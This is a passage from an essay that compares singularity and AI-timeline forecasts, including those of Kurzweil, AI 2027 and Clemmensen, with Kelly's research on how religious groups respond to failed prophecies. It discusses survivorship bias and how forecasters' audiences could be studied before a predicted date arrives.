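*AI 2027* does better on all four tests, but its situation has been easier so far. It revised its dates while the main one was still ahead, when admitting an error does less damage, whereas Kurzweil had to account for a year that was over. The revision still drew criticism, with eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describing the team as "backpedaling".

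Kurzweil kept his main dates, but that also doesn't prove he ignored the evidence. Progress in AI since 2010 has made 2029 look more plausible, so he had little reason to change that date. His generous grading of his predictions for 2009 is better evidence that he tried to rescue failed predictions.

### What Kelly's findings would imply for AI

The survivorship bias that Kelly found in studies of religious groups could also affect the AI record, though this is an inference and nobody has counted the missing cases. All six cases involve people who left enough writing for others to trace. A small group that expected a singularity by 2010, then shut down its website and disbanded, would be easy to miss.

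Some forecasts are forgotten even when the forecaster is famous. Fisher and Severini describe how, in the early 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That date has passed too, but Adams left no movement to explain the missed date, and most histories of the singularity omit him.

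Counting groups that disbanded could also create the opposite error. The Extropy Institute announced its closure in the month of Clemmensen's deadline, but it had never adopted his date. A researcher who knew only the timing might record it as a group that disbanded because its prophecy failed. Kelly's method therefore depends on good evidence that a group relied on the date.

According to Kelly, the authority of the Bible protects some religious groups when a prediction fails. Public trends such as Moore's law may also protect AI forecasters in this way, although this too is an inference. If Kurzweil gets a date wrong, his readers can blame his interpretation and still trust the data on computing costs. Clemmensen had no similar support for his date, which he himself called arbitrary.

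The analogy is limited because the text of the Bible is fixed, whereas chips could stop improving, and the authority behind the predictions would then have failed. The cases also don't fit the pattern neatly. Yudkowsky's institute survived even though his early dates depended heavily on his own judgement. Kurzweil was already a well-known inventor when he made his predictions, which may explain his lasting audience better than his use of public data.

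No known study measured belief or recruitment in any of these communities both before and after a predicted date failed. Hughes surveyed the World Transhumanist Association's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007, before and after Clemmensen's 2006 deadline. He reports their politics and religion but does not compare how many expected a singularity before and after the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned the same people twice, but no major predicted date passed in between.

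Researchers could still study responses to upcoming dates properly by starting before the deadline, as Balch and colleagues did in Montana. A similar study of *AI 2027*'s readers would have to begin before December 2027.
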